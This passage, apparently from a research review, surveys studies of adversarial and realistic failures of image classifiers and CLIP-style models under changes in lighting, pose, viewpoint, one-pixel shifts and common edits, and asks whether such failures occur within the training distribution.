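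High-dimensional geometry explains little of even the small in-distribution effect. If all 1,200 latent numbers were standard normal, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality would guarantee an error within a distance of 0.075 for only about 1.5% of drawings, but the network was wrong on 5.2% after the attack. The remaining errors were usually closer to the true boundary than ordinary drawings were, though not as close as the errors on random test drawings.

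The pixel attacks worked on drawings at any distance from the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on drawings with random noise added to the pixels, which extended the training distribution to cover changes of that size. This network was 92.84% accurate under the pixel attack, and its errors were again mostly near the true boundary.

More data and a lower error rate may therefore remove most in-distribution failures. With about 33,000 training drawings instead of 66 million, test accuracy on Squiggles was only 89.35%. Doubling the width and height of the drawings raised accuracy to 99.59%, and the strongest latent attack then lowered it only to 98.62%. Recognising rendered objects is a different task, so these results don't show how much more data the networks of Madan and colleagues would need.

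### Changing the light in photographs

Renderer-based attacks predate the work of Madan and colleagues. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, altered the lighting and shape of rendered objects until classifiers mislabelled them, but did not restrict the images to a training distribution. More recent studies start with photographs and use generative models to change the scene.

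Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used a diffusion model to relight 300 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. They placed three artificial light sources in each picture and used an evolutionary search to adjust their position, brightness and spread. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of CLIP on the original pictures, on randomly relit ones and under the worst lighting the search found.

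| Network | Original | Random lighting | Worst lighting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

Random lighting alone accounted for a third to three-fifths of each drop. It also made the pictures look less natural. On a four-point scale of naturalness, GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 3.65 and the randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56. Some of the failures may therefore come from the relighting model's mistakes. Nobody knows whether these pictures are in the distribution that CLIP learned from, and the researchers describe unusual lighting as out-of-distribution.

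*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) targets the same four networks with lighting designed for use in real scenes. The lighting may still be unlikely in the training data, even though a camera could record such a scene.

### Turning objects and generating new pictures

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) changed the pose of objects in 300 ImageNet pictures. The method cuts out the object, builds a 3D version from the single view, turns, moves or resizes it, and blends it back into the background. Six numbers describe each change. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 98.0% on the original pictures to 62.6% with random changes and 18.0% with the worst changes the search found. Attacks designed on another CLIP model lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about pictures from 75.4% to 50.3%, but random changes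 alone lowered it to 56.3%.

They also reproduced the poses with 12 real objects and filmed them. OpenCLIP classified 51.3% of the 3,807 video frames correctly. It had classified 100% of the objects correctly in their normal poses and none of the generated pictures. A real camera can therefore record failures of this kind, but the video doesn't show that they are common in the training distribution. Ruan and colleagues blame the failures on training data that lack certain poses, which would make them a problem of rare or missing examples.

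*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka and Abbas, 2024) found that people recognised objects in unusual poses better than every network tested except Gemini 1.5, which did very well. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the networks' level. The poses were unusual by design, so this study too provides little evidence about typical inputs.

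Other researchers generate the whole picture. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards pictures that a classifier mislabels, for example by asking for a tiger while pushing a ResNet-50 towards the label "toilet paper". It compares the results statistically with ordinary ImageNet pictures and with ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers often get wrong. This comparison describes the generated pictures as a group, so it can't establish that any one of them belongs to the distribution of real photographs.

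### Small changes in viewpoint

Some studies avoid unrealistic pictures by using many views of the same object. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (*Not all Views are Created Equal*, 2024) used renderings of 8,200 household products at five-degree intervals and videos of about 19,000 real objects. For nine image models, they measured how much the model's internal features changed between neighbouring views, and labelled the 3% of views with the largest changes unstable.

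They divided the unstable views into two groups. "Accidental" views hide an object's shape, as when a painting is seen exactly from the side, so mistakes on them are understandable. The others appeared to be rare in training data. On the videos, CLIP's accuracy was 78.6% for stable views, 68.5% for rare ones and 48.4% for accidental ones.

The nine models agreed moderately about which views were accidental, with an average overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. For rare views the overlap was only 0.12. The true classes are the same for every model, so the models should have agreed more if the geometry of those classes caused the instability. But errors in the automatic grouping could partly explain the low overlap. The researchers also inferred which views were rare from the models' features, without access to the training distributions.

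Two studies measure viewpoint effects without the artefacts of edited photographs, but neither establishes in-distribution errors:

- *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested image encoders on outlining objects from new camera angles. Every encoder did worse as the angle changed, and the DINO family did best. The test deliberately used views missing from the reference pictures.
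- *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) rendered fixed 3D scenes and found that moving the camera from overhead to eye level changed CLIP's scores for how well the images matched their descriptions by 21% to 39%. These are changes in a score, and some may be justified, because a person also sees different things from the two positions.

### One pixel to the side

Photographs are most likely to be in-distribution when they are close to what a camera would ordinarily take. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, shifted images by one pixel to imitate a tiny turn of the camera. This significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Even networks built to ignore shifts that wrap around the edge of the picture could be fooled by a realistic shift 11% of the time.

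A photograph moved by one pixel should be about as plausible as the original, so these cases are closer to in-distribution adversarial examples than pictures with changed lighting or poses are. Shifman and Weiss also describe a method that reduces the failure rate to below 5% and lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Such a large improvement with so little loss of accuracy would be surprising if high-dimensional geometry made these failures unavoidable.

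Everyday edits have similar effects. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. The models were generally not robust to these edits, which also reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on their outputs. Pictures on the internet have often been edited in these ways before they are collected for training, so many of the altered pictures are plausibly in-distribution. Madan and colleagues could verify this for a rendered image because they knew the distribution, but nobody can do so for an individual photograph.
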